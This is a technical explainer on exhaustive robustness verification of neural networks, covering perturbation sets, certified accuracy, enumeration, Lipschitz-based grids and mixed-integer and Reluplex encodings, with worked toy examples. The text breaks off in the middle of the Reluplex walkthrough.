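# Exhaustive verification of neural network robustness: methods, cost and dependence on the model

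## What a proof of robustness claims

Robustness verification is the task of proving that no change of a stated kind can alter a neural network's answer to a given input. The field exists because a trained network can classify a photograph correctly and then misclassify a copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such copies take fairly little computation to find but seldom turn up by chance. Ordinary testing therefore cannot rule them out, because a network can classify thousands of randomly disturbed photographs correctly even when a copy that it would misclassify lies close to each of them. Engineers who want to put networks into aircraft need stronger evidence. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, aim to verify networks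 that detect the runway during landing.

Verification is exhaustive when it accounts for every allowed change. Understanding what that involves requires a description of both the model and the changes.

### The model and the allowed changes

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and (except in the last layer) passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards.

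Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs and all biases at zero. For the input (0, 1), the three neurons in the first hidden layer compute 1, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The third neuron computes the second input minus the first, so it switches off, outputting zero, when the first input is larger. The network is a linear formula as long as no neuron switches on or off, and each switch changes the formula. A real network has thousands of neurons that can switch.

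A robustness claim has no content until someone writes down which changed inputs it covers. This collection is the perturbation set, S(x), and it contains the original input x as well. Five forms are common:

- Every pixel may change by at most ε. This is the ℓ∞ ball, after the norm that measures the largest single change, and geometrically it is a box with one side per pixel. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. That lets each colour value move by two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
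- At most k pixels may change, but to any value (the ℓ0 set). Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, point out that this set is no single convex region, since each choice of pixels gives a separate problem. The number of choices grows exponentially, which is the difficulty that *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) addresses.
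- All pixels inside one rectangle of fixed size may change freely, wherever in the image the rectangle lies. This is the patch set.
- The image may rotate, or its brightness or contrast may shift, within a stated range. One number, such as the angle, then generates every member. The members still form an awkward shape, because rotated pixels land between grid positions and software has to interpolate their values.
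- Words may give way to similar words. In the film reviews of Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, "best" may become "better", "made" may become "delivered" and "films" may become "movies", in any combination.

Word substitutions show why the perturbation set needs a careful definition. An earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues swapped one word at a time and recomputed the permitted swaps after each change, so one swap could allow or rule out another. Jia and colleagues found the resulting set hard to define, and instead gave each position in the original sentence its own list of substitutes. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) uses the same approach. The list for each word contains its nearest neighbours in a space where words of similar meaning lie close together, and the perturbation set is every sentence formed by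 choosing, at each position, the original word or one from its list.

A proof about any of these sets cannot show whether the set resembles the disturbances that a deployed system encounters.

### The claim, and why an attack cannot prove it

Let y be the correct class of x. The margin of an input x′ is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class. The robustness claim is then

$$\text{for all } x' \in S(x):\qquad \text{margin}(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x') > 0 .$$

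Equivalently, the smallest margin anywhere in the set is positive. Most verifiers use this second form because they don't have to find the smallest margin exactly. A guaranteed lower bound on it is enough if that bound is above zero. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the less compute-intensive verifiers in these terms.

The claim covers correctness as well as stability, since x belongs to its own perturbation set and must have a positive margin too. Definitions that require only an unchanged answer are weaker. As Brau and colleagues observe, a network that is confidently wrong at x can be provably stable there, and the proof then guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The claim is also limited to x and its neighbourhood, so robustness at another input needs a separate proof.

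For example, suppose a toy network has a single input x, originally 0, which may take any value from −1 to 1. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The correct class always scores 1.5, and the only other class scores the sum of the two neurons, which is |x|. The margin is therefore 1.5 − |x|, which is at least 0.5 for every allowed input, so the claim is true.

An attack searches for an adversarial example, a member of the perturbation set that the classifier gets wrong. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the set. On the toy network, every value that such a search tries has a positive margin, but this does not show that the untried values do too. If the correct class had scored 0.9 instead, the input x = 1 would have had a margin of −0.1,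 which would have disproved the claim. An attack can therefore disprove the claim with one input, but it cannot prove it however long it runs, because a proof has to account for every member of the set.

In practice, attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems with planted adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding. Every robustness claim in it is false, but someone who relied on failed attacks would accept many of them. Brau and colleagues describe a similar pattern in defences against adversarial examples, where many methods looked robust until somebody improved the attack.

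### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a robustness claim or find an adversarial example. It is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the claim or finds an adversarial example. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that also decides most cases.

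In practice a run ends in one of four ways:

| Outcome | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Proved | Every member of the perturbation set has a positive margin, if the verifier is sound |
| Refuted | The claim is false; the verifier returns an adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the network |
| Unknown | Nothing; the method finished without deciding |
| Timeout | Nothing; the time limit passed first |

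The toy network shows how a sound verifier can return "unknown" for a true claim. Suppose the verifier bounds each neuron separately. With x between −1 and 1, each of the two neurons lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2 and the margin is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the claim. No input reaches it because the two neurons are never on together, which the separate bounds don't take into account. Das and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of such methods: the region that encloses the network's possible outputs can be too coarse to prove a true claim.

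According to Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a verifier can usually have only two of soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time. Early verifiers were slow, which was tolerable for small networks. Many later ones are incomplete so that they can handle larger networks. Even a complete verifier needs a time limit in practice. In a typical example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allowed the complete verifier α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of search per question and recorded unfinished questions as unknown. These made up 1% of questions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 5% on an aircraft-taxiing model. Recording timeouts as "unknown" is common, but it hides a useful distinction, because more time may turn a timeout into an answer, while an incomplete method that has finished will return the same "unknown" again.

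Hardly anyone proposes giving up soundness. The scoring rules of the yearly verification competition show how much the field values it. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct proof or a correct adversarial example earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

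A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code has a bug. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) included tests on networks for which the exact size of the smallest damaging change was known in advance. Any claim of robustness over a slightly larger perturbation set was therefore false, but a popular verifier reported some of these claims as proved. The cause was a bug in its handling of "or" conditions, which its developers have since corrected. The search for an adversarial example is written with these conditions because a robustness claim fails if any other class wins.

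### Two senses of "exhaustive"

If the perturbation set is finite and small enough, one can run the model on every member and check the outputs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, did this for image transformations with a tool named VeriVis. An angle of rotation can take infinitely many values, but a digital image has whole-number pixel positions and colour values, so angles that differ very slightly give the same image after rounding. VeriVis picks one angle for each distinct image that can result (at most 95,496 for rotations of up to two degrees either way on a 299 × 299 image) and runs the model on each image. The procedure needs no information about the model's internals, so Pei and colleagues could apply it to commercial image-recognition services from Google, Microsoft and others.

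This kind of enumeration is sound and complete, and a system can sometimes be modified to make it possible. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) placed a rounding step in front of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, so that the network receives only inputs from a finite grid. The guarantee applies to the network together with its rounding step, so the deployed system must keep that step.

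A continuous set has infinitely many members, so checking them one by one is impossible. Exhaustive verification instead covers the set with regions and proves each region safe as a whole. The toy network needs two regions. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0 and the first is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always 0 and the second is at most 1, which gives the same bound. Together the two regions contain every allowed input, so this proves the claim that earlier came out "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how state-of-the-art complete verifiers do this recursively, dividing the problem into parts that are easier to decide.

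Covering requires much more information than enumeration. To bound the margin over a region, the verifier must have the network's weights, biases and order of operations, an assumption that Meng and colleagues call the white-box setting. It also needs a rule for each kind of operation that converts bounds on the inputs into bounds on the outputs, so it cannot handle a network containing an operation for which it has no rule. Enumeration works on any model that accepts the same inputs, but it must be rerun for each model.

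Both procedures can be applied to rotation. VeriVis lists the distinct rotated images. Cohen and colleagues instead take a whole interval of angles, compute a lower and an upper line that bound each pixel's value, and pass the enclosed region to a verifier. The region also contains images that no rotation produces, so verification can fail on a network that is in fact robust. Splitting the interval into shorter pieces tightens the fit. Even for the same range of angles, the two results differ slightly, because VeriVis's result applies to rounded images, while the enclosure covers every real-valued angle with unrounded pixel values.

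A proof about a finite set of inputs does not always enumerate them. The film reviews used by Jia and colleagues have finitely many variants, but far too many to run. The proof instead draws a box around the vectors that represent the permitted words at each position, and propagates those boxes through the network.

### Certified accuracy

Papers usually summarize results for single inputs as certified accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved robustness.

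Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly. The verifier proves the claim for 60 of those, finds adversarial examples for 20, and returns "unknown" or times out on the other 15. Ordinary ("clean") accuracy is 95%, and certified accuracy is 60%. The true share of images on which the network is both correct and robust is between 60%, if all 15 undecided claims are false, and 75%, if all are true. Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound. An evaluation that used only attacks and found the same 20 failures would have reported 75%, an upper bound. Terms vary between papers, so a metric's name may not show which bound it is. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls the proved share "empirical robust accuracy", although "empirical" elsewhere usually means measured by attack.

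The 60% depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network. With a longer limit, the verifier might prove some of the 15 undecided images robust without any change to the network. The figure also applies to only one perturbation set. If ε shrinks to zero, the set contains only the original image, and the true robust accuracy rises to the clean accuracy of 95%.

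## Counting the allowed inputs and running the model on each

Whether enumeration is feasible depends on the size of the perturbation set and how many inputs the model can process per second. Both are easy to work out before starting.

### How many changed images there are

Take a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, the format of MNIST, in which each of the 784 pixels has one of 256 brightness levels. A pixel that changes can move to any of the 255 other levels. If exactly k pixels change, the number of changed images is

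$$\binom{784}{k}\cdot 255^k ,$$

where the first factor counts the ways to choose the pixels and the second counts the ways to set them. Suppose the model processes a million images per second.

| Allowed change | Changed images | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, to any level | 199,920 | 0.2 seconds |
| Two pixels, to any level | about 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | about 5.5 hours |
| Three pixels, to any level | about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | about 42 years |
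| Every pixel, by at most one level | about 10³⁷⁴ | never |

In the last row, each pixel can go down one level, stay the same or go up one, which gives 3⁷⁸⁴ images. Most images have slightly fewer variants, because a fully black or fully white pixel can change in only one direction, but even an entirely black image has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. No person could see a change of one level in 256, so the size of a perturbation set has little to do with how visible the changes are.

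More computing power raises the limit only slightly. A thousand machines would finish the three-pixel case in about 15 days, but a fourth pixel multiplies the number of inputs by roughly 50,000, so they would need about 2,100 years. There are only about 80 million ways to choose three pixels out of 784, so most of the work comes from the pixels' values. Some verifiers therefore enumerate the positions and cover the values with regions.

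### Transformations of a whole image

Rotations, brightness shifts and similar transformations give much smaller sets of inputs, because one or two numbers specify each image. The difficulty is listing every distinct image. Under rotation, each pixel moves along an arc, and its rounded position changes only where the arc crosses a line halfway between two grid positions. Pei and colleagues' tool, VeriVis, computes the angle of each crossing for every pixel, which gives the full list of angles to test.

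For a 224 × 224 image, the counts range from 3 for reflections to 250,000 for slight shears. Brightness shifts of up to 100 levels either way give 200 images, and contrast changes between half and double give 32,512. The paper is inconsistent about rotations of up to two degrees. Its introduction gives 95,496 for a 299 × 299 image, but its table of counts gives that number for 224 × 224 and 225,552 for 299 × 299. The table is probably right, since its counts grow roughly as the cube of the image's width. Cubic growth is expected because the number of pixels grows with the square of the width, and the distance a typical pixel travels grows with the width.

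On a laptop with a graphics card, checking VGG-19, a large image classifier, on one image took 5 seconds for brightness, about 12 minutes for rotation and about 31 minutes for shear. Commercial services are slower because every image has to be sent over the internet. Pei and colleagues tested these services only on transformations with fewer variants, but at the response time they measured for Google's service (about 0.9 seconds) and a price of $0.001 per query, checking all 95,496 rotations of one image would take about a day and cost about $95. Combining transformations multiplies the counts, so nine degrees of smoothing, 200 brightness shifts and 400 translations give 720,000 images.

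Pei and colleagues ran 100,000 test images through MobileNet, a compact classifier, under four transformations with at most four variants each. On average, only 31.7% of the images kept the same answer under every variant, while MobileNet's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%. The shares of stable images are exact because the model was run on every allowed variant. They may include misclassified images, since they measure only whether the answer stayed the same.

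For brightness shifts, the enumeration also found up to 64.8 times more failures than a gradient-based attack. One adversarial example is enough to refute a robustness claim, so the gap matters less than its size suggests, but it shows that an attack can leave much of even a 200-member set unexplored.

### Rounding the inputs of a small controller

The aircraft collision-avoidance network to which Jia and Rinard added a rounding step has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Engineers first compute a table of scores for each possible advisory, such as "weak left" or "strong right", at fixed values of these inputs. They then train networks to reproduce the table, because the full table takes two gigabytes and the networks only 2.4 megabytes. Jia and Rinard round each input to the nearest value in the table. With 32 distances,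 41 bearings, 41 headings and 4 values for each speed, the network can receive only

$$32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$$

different inputs.

Jia and Rinard trained a small network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and a larger one with seven layers of 100. Running all 860,672 inputs on a single processor core took 0.384 seconds for the small network and 0.866 seconds for the larger one. The outputs from that one run can be used to check any number of safety properties, since each property only restricts the outputs for some of the inputs. They also compared the method with ReluVal, a verifier that bounds the network's behaviour over regions of inputs, on a property that many verifiers find slow. ReluVal took 0.622 seconds on the small network and 171 seconds on the larger one. The property applies to only 60 of the rounded inputs, and checking them took 0.002 seconds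 on each network.

However, the enumeration covers only the network with rounded inputs, while ReluVal's result covers the original network. Whether rounding is acceptable depends on the application. Jia and Rinard point to earlier simulations in which advisories looked up from the nearest table entry still avoided collisions effectively. The enumeration can also run on the deployed software itself, which removes the risk of floating-point differences between the verifier and the network.

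*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the idea from single advisories to whole encounters between aircraft. It rounds the state of the encounter and works backwards from collisions to find which states could lead to them. The network's size and architecture affect only how long each run takes.

### Brute force on a small transformer

Enumeration can also settle claims about every possible input if there are few enough inputs to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Running a model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models. Overall accuracy doesn't establish local robustness at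 any particular input, but the number of inputs to check limits enumeration in both cases.

The brute-force proof took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because brute force was not feasible for longer ones. They estimated that sequences of 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

Knowing how the model works makes a shorter proof possible. These transformers have a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average over the numbers in the sequence. Gross and colleagues proved that, because of this averaging, a model that is correct on certain simpler sequences must also be correct on the more complicated ones built from the same numbers. The simpler sequences contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking only these cut the computation to about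 2²⁵ operations, some four million times less, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. For sequences of 20 numbers, the same strategy proved an accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

The argument has two drawbacks compared with brute force. The accuracy it proves is lower than the true accuracy, because a sequence counts as wrong unless the argument proves that the model gets it right. It also requires a model with one attention layer and nothing else, while brute force does not.

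### Covering a continuous set with a grid

Rounding makes a continuous set finite by changing the system. A grid can instead prove a claim about the original system, provided that the margin cannot change too fast between grid points. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. Any such L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. Suppose also that every member x′ of the perturbation set lies within distance d of some grid point z. Then

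$$\text{margin}(x') \;\ge\; \text{margin}(z) - L\,d .$$

If the margin exceeds L·d at every grid point, it is positive everywhere in the set, and the claim holds.

The toy network from the previous section has the margin 1.5 − |x| for x between −1 and 1. The margin changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so L = 1. Two grid points, −0.5 and 0.5, are enough to verify the network. Every allowed input lies within d = 0.5 of one of them, so L·d = 0.5. The margin is 1.0 at both points, so it is at least 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every allowed input.

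The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 10 values per input, a network with five inputs has 100,000 grid points, and running it on all of them takes a moment. An MNIST classifier, with 784 inputs, would have 10⁷⁸⁴. Even with two values per input, the coarsest grid that divides every side of the box, the five-input network has 32 points and the MNIST classifier has about 10²³⁶.

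The choice of distance can further increase the number of grid points needed. If distance means the largest change to any single input, d is half the grid spacing in any number of dimensions. With Euclidean distance, the centre of a grid cell is about 1.1 spacings from the nearest grid point in five dimensions but 14 spacings in 784, so the grid would also have to be much finer.

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same pattern in MaxSens, a verifier that divides the inputs into cells and uses a Lipschitz constant to enclose the outputs of each cell. Its running time scales well with the number of layers but poorly with the number of inputs.

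### A discretised search without a Lipschitz constant

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make exhaustive search work on image classifiers of realistic size. Their tool, DLV, explores a region around an input in fixed steps called manipulations, each of which moves any subset of the chosen dimensions up or down by a set amount. Starting from the original input, DLV applies every possible step, then every possible step from each new point, until it leaves the region. The boxes spanned by these steps must together cover the whole region. If the network gives every visited point the same class as the original input, it is safe with respect to the manipulations.

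This is weaker than robustness, because the class might change between two visited points and change back. Huang and colleagues prove that the search establishes robustness if every manipulation is minimal. A manipulation is minimal when no point in the box between its start and its end has a class different from both. If the start and end of a minimal manipulation share a class, every point between them has that class, so checking the ends is enough.

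Minimality, like the Lipschitz constant in the grid argument, rules out a change of class between tested inputs, but it is much harder to establish. Proving that a step is minimal requires showing that the box between its ends contains no other class, which is close to the original question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. In digital images, no valid image lies between two neighbouring brightness levels, so steps of one level would satisfy the condition in principle, but using them would mean checking the 10³⁷⁴ images counted above.

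DLV responds by refining the search layer by layer. After searching one layer, it chooses a region in the next that covers everything in the earlier region. It then chooses smaller steps, so that a sequence of steps in the new layer reproduces each step in the old one. The search continues until it finds a change of class or reaches the output layer. DLV searches deeper layers because they are thought to separate the classes more cleanly. If it finds a change of class in a hidden layer, it uses a constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions) to look for an input image that produces those neuron values. If there is none, it discards the case.

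A small example shows why refinement is necessary. Huang and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, then searched the square extending one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). At the input layer, the search visited nine points and found no change of class, although the square contained points of the other class. The search found one when it took finer steps in the first hidden layer. Stopping at the input layer would have meant accepting a false claim of robustness, and the method does not guarantee that the last layer's steps are fine enough either.

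For image classifiers, DLV relies on further shortcuts:

- It varies only some of the neurons in a layer, choosing those whose values lie farthest from the layer's average. For an MNIST network this meant at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer.
- It groups these neurons into features, assumes that the features are independent and searches them one at a time. With 40 neurons that can each go up, stay or go down, a joint search would have about 10¹⁹ combinations.
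- It requires the steps in one layer to reproduce those of the layer before only approximately, because exact refinement led to very small steps and too much computation.

With these shortcuts, DLV ran on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It found a change to one street sign that made the network classify it as a bird house, and reported another sign safe when up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer could change. Anyone can confirm the first result by running the network on the altered image. The second is less certain because it assumes, without proof, that the steps are minimal, and it covers under 1% of the layer's values. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* therefore lists the original DLV as complete but possibly not sound. The survey's own reimplementation is sound but not complete.

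### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

A known Lipschitz constant L can replace the minimality assumption, and it also lets the search evaluate fewer points where the margin is large. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a tool that searches this way. For a function of one variable, DeepGO evaluates the function at a few points and draws two lines down from each, one on either side, with steepness L. The function cannot drop below these lines, which together form a sawtooth beneath it. DeepGO then evaluates the function at the lowest point of the sawtooth, redraws the lines and repeats until the lowest value it has found is close enough to the bottom of the sawtooth.

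On the toy network, the search would start at −1 and 1, where the margin is 0.5. The lines from these two points meet at x = 0 at a height of −0.5, which is too low to prove the claim. The margin at 0 is 1.5, and with this point added, the sawtooth never falls below 0.5, so three evaluations are enough.

When several inputs may change, DeepGO nests these searches, so each evaluation in the search over the first input requires a complete search over the second, and so on. The number of runs therefore depends on how many inputs may change, and a larger network only makes each run slower. On six networks with two inputs, Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO took 0.4 to 15.1 seconds. Reluplex, a verifier that reasons about individual neurons, timed out on four of them, although its results came from an earlier paper and a different computer.

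On digit classifiers with up to 19 layers, they allowed eight pixels to take any value. For one image of a zero, they proved that the network's confidence in "0" could not fall below 74.36%. Since the confidences add up to 100%, no other digit could have a higher confidence. Eight pixels are a small part of an image, and nesting makes the computation grow roughly exponentially with the number of pixels.

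All of this depends on L being large enough. Ruan and colleagues show how to compute a safe value from the weights. For each type of layer, they bound how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. For example, the bound for a layer of sigmoid neurons is half the norm of the weight matrix, where the norm measures how much the matrix can stretch its input. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a value of L for the whole network.

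The product is safe but often too large, because it allows for every layer stretching its input as much as possible at the same time. On the toy network it gives L = 2, twice the true value, because it doesn't account for the two neurons never being on together. The two-point grid then fails, since L·d is now 1.0 and the margins at the grid points are no larger, but four points are enough. Doubling L doubles the number of grid points in one dimension and multiplies it by 2ⁿ with n inputs.

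A smaller constant would save a great deal of work, and Ruan and colleagues also describe a version of their search that estimates one from the model's behaviour. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points and multiplies it by a safety factor. They argue that the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit, as the points fill the interval, but a real search stops after finitely many points, when the estimate may still be too small.

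If the correct class in the toy network scored 0.9 instead of 1.5, the claim would be false at x = 1. The margin would be 0.4 at both grid points, −0.5 and 0.5, so the observed slope between them would be zero. Multiplying that slope by any safety factor would still give L = 0, and the grid argument would then "prove" the false claim.

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the grid argument to estimate the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They note that a tight constant is difficult to estimate, so they assume that some constant exists and search with a preset step size. Their error bounds hold only if the step is small enough for the network's true constant.

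A constant computed from the weights avoids this risk but, unlike enumeration, requires access to the weights and a valid bound for every type of layer. Anyone who retrains the network has to compute the constant again.

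## Encoding a ReLU network as an exact problem

The grid argument needs a limit on how fast the margin can change. A ReLU network can be checked exhaustively without one, because its formula changes only where a neuron switches on or off. Dividing the perturbation set along those switches gives pieces in which the network is linear, so standard software can find the smallest margin in each piece exactly.

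### One linear problem per activation pattern

An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU in the network is on or off. Fixing the pattern makes each ReLU linear, so the first layer's outputs are linear functions of the network's input x. The second layer's values are weighted sums of those outputs, so they are also linear functions of x, and the same is true of each later layer, up to and including the scores.

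The pattern also limits which inputs are possible. A neuron with input z is on when z ≥ 0 and off when z ≤ 0. The overlap at z = 0 is harmless because both rules give an output of zero there. Since z is a linear function of x, each condition is a linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities form the pattern's activation region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that this region is convex. The smallest margin in a region can therefore be found by linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Because the margin subtracts the highest score of any other class, a verifier solves one linear program per rival class and takes the smallest result.

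A neuron that stays on or stays off throughout the perturbation set does not increase the number of possible activation patterns. The other neurons are called unstable. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ patterns, so deciding whether the network is robust requires solving at most 2ⁿ linear programs per rival class.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which may each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Its two neurons receive

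$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

and its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Neuron 1 switches along one diagonal of the square of allowed inputs and neuron 2 along the other, so the activation regions are four triangles.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Region | Margin in the region | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5, wherever x₁ = 1 |
| on | off | −x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
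| off | on | x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 2.5 | 2.5, everywhere |

A linear function on a triangle takes its smallest value at a corner, so checking each row only requires computing the margin at the corners. In the first row, the corners are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with margins of 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The smallest margin in the whole square is 0.5, so the claim is true. This is the exact minimum rather than just a lower bound, since the input (1, 1) attains it. If the constant in the margin were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the same calculation would give −0.5 and return (1, 1) as an adversarial example. The method is therefore complete as well as sound.

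All four patterns occur here, but larger networks usually have many patterns that no input produces. Suppose the example had a third neuron that received x₁ alone. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this neuron cannot be off when the other two are firmly on, or on when they are firmly off. That leaves six regions instead of eight. A verifier has to find the impossible patterns itself, which can take as much work as solving the cases.

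Papers sometimes count "linear regions" instead of activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick show that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions. It can have fewer because neighbouring activation regions can share a formula, for instance when the neuron that switches has no effect on later layers. Counts of linear regions need care because *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists six commonly used definitions of the term.

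### The mixed-integer encoding

Solving every case separately is easy with two unstable neurons, but with 50 there could be about 10¹⁵ cases. A mixed-integer linear program combines them into a single problem, which lets a solver rule out many cases at once. It is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. Suppose a neuron's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The encoding represents its output h = ReLU(z) with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

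$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

If a = 1, the neuron is on. The last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the neuron is off. The third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The remaining constraint in each case (h ≤ u when the neuron is on, z ≥ l when it is off) excludes nothing if the limits are valid. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that, with valid limits, the constraints allow exactly the true behaviour of the ReLU.

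In the example, z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2, so the whole verification problem is to minimise 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
&-1 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad -1 \le x_2 \le 1, \quad a_1, a_2 \in \{0, 1\},\\
&h_1 \ge 0, \quad h_1 \ge x_1 + x_2, \quad h_1 \le 2a_1, \quad h_1 \le x_1 + x_2 + 2(1 - a_1),\\
&h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge x_1 - x_2, \quad h_2 \le 2a_2, \quad h_2 \le x_1 - x_2 + 2(1 - a_2).
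\end{aligned}$$

The four settings of a₁ and a₂ are the four rows of the table, and the minimum is again 0.5.

Limits that are too narrow make the verifier unsound. With u = 0.5 for both neurons, the constraints would exclude the input (1, 0), where both neurons output 1, and the solver would report a smallest margin of 1.5. If the constant in the margin were 1.5, the solver would report a minimum of 0.5 instead of the true −0.5, and the verifier would accept a false claim as proven.

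Limits that are too wide are safe but slow the solver down. A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give a direct proof of what this does to a single neuron: h may then lie anywhere between the true ReLU and the straight line

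$$h = \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

At z = 0 a ReLU outputs 0, but the line allows an output of 1 when the limits are −2 and 2, and 50 when they are −100 and 100. A looser line puts the solver's first answer further below the true margin, and the solver then has to fix more variables at 0 or 1 before the answer is good enough.

Tight limits can also remove binary variables. Suppose the example's perturbation set were smaller, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4. Both neurons' inputs would then lie between 0.1 and 1.4, so both neurons would always be on, and a single linear program would be enough to check the claim. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) calls this encoding the root of many verification algorithms and also uses binary variables only for unstable neurons.

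### Reluplex: postponing the choice between on and off

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did without binary variables in *Reluplex*. Their verifier extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, so that it can delay fixing a neuron as on or off, and often never needs to. It searches for an input that violates the claim, and proves the claim by showing that none exists.

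The simplex method keeps a current value, a lower limit and an upper limit for every variable. A set of equations expresses some of the variables, called basic, in terms of the others. The method changes only non-basic variables directly and updates the basic ones to match, so the equations always hold even though some values may lie outside their limits. To correct a basic variable, the method first swaps its role with that of a non-basic variable that can still move within its limits, a step called a pivot. The search ends when all values are within their limits, which gives a solution, or when some basic variable is outside its limits and no non-basic variable can move within its own limits to bring it back, which proves that there is no solution.

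Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output. The simplex method treats them separately, so their values may temporarily violate f = max(0, b). Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with the same two neurons as the earlier toy network, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose outputs add up to y. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

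1. Every variable starts at 0. Since y is below its lower limit, Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
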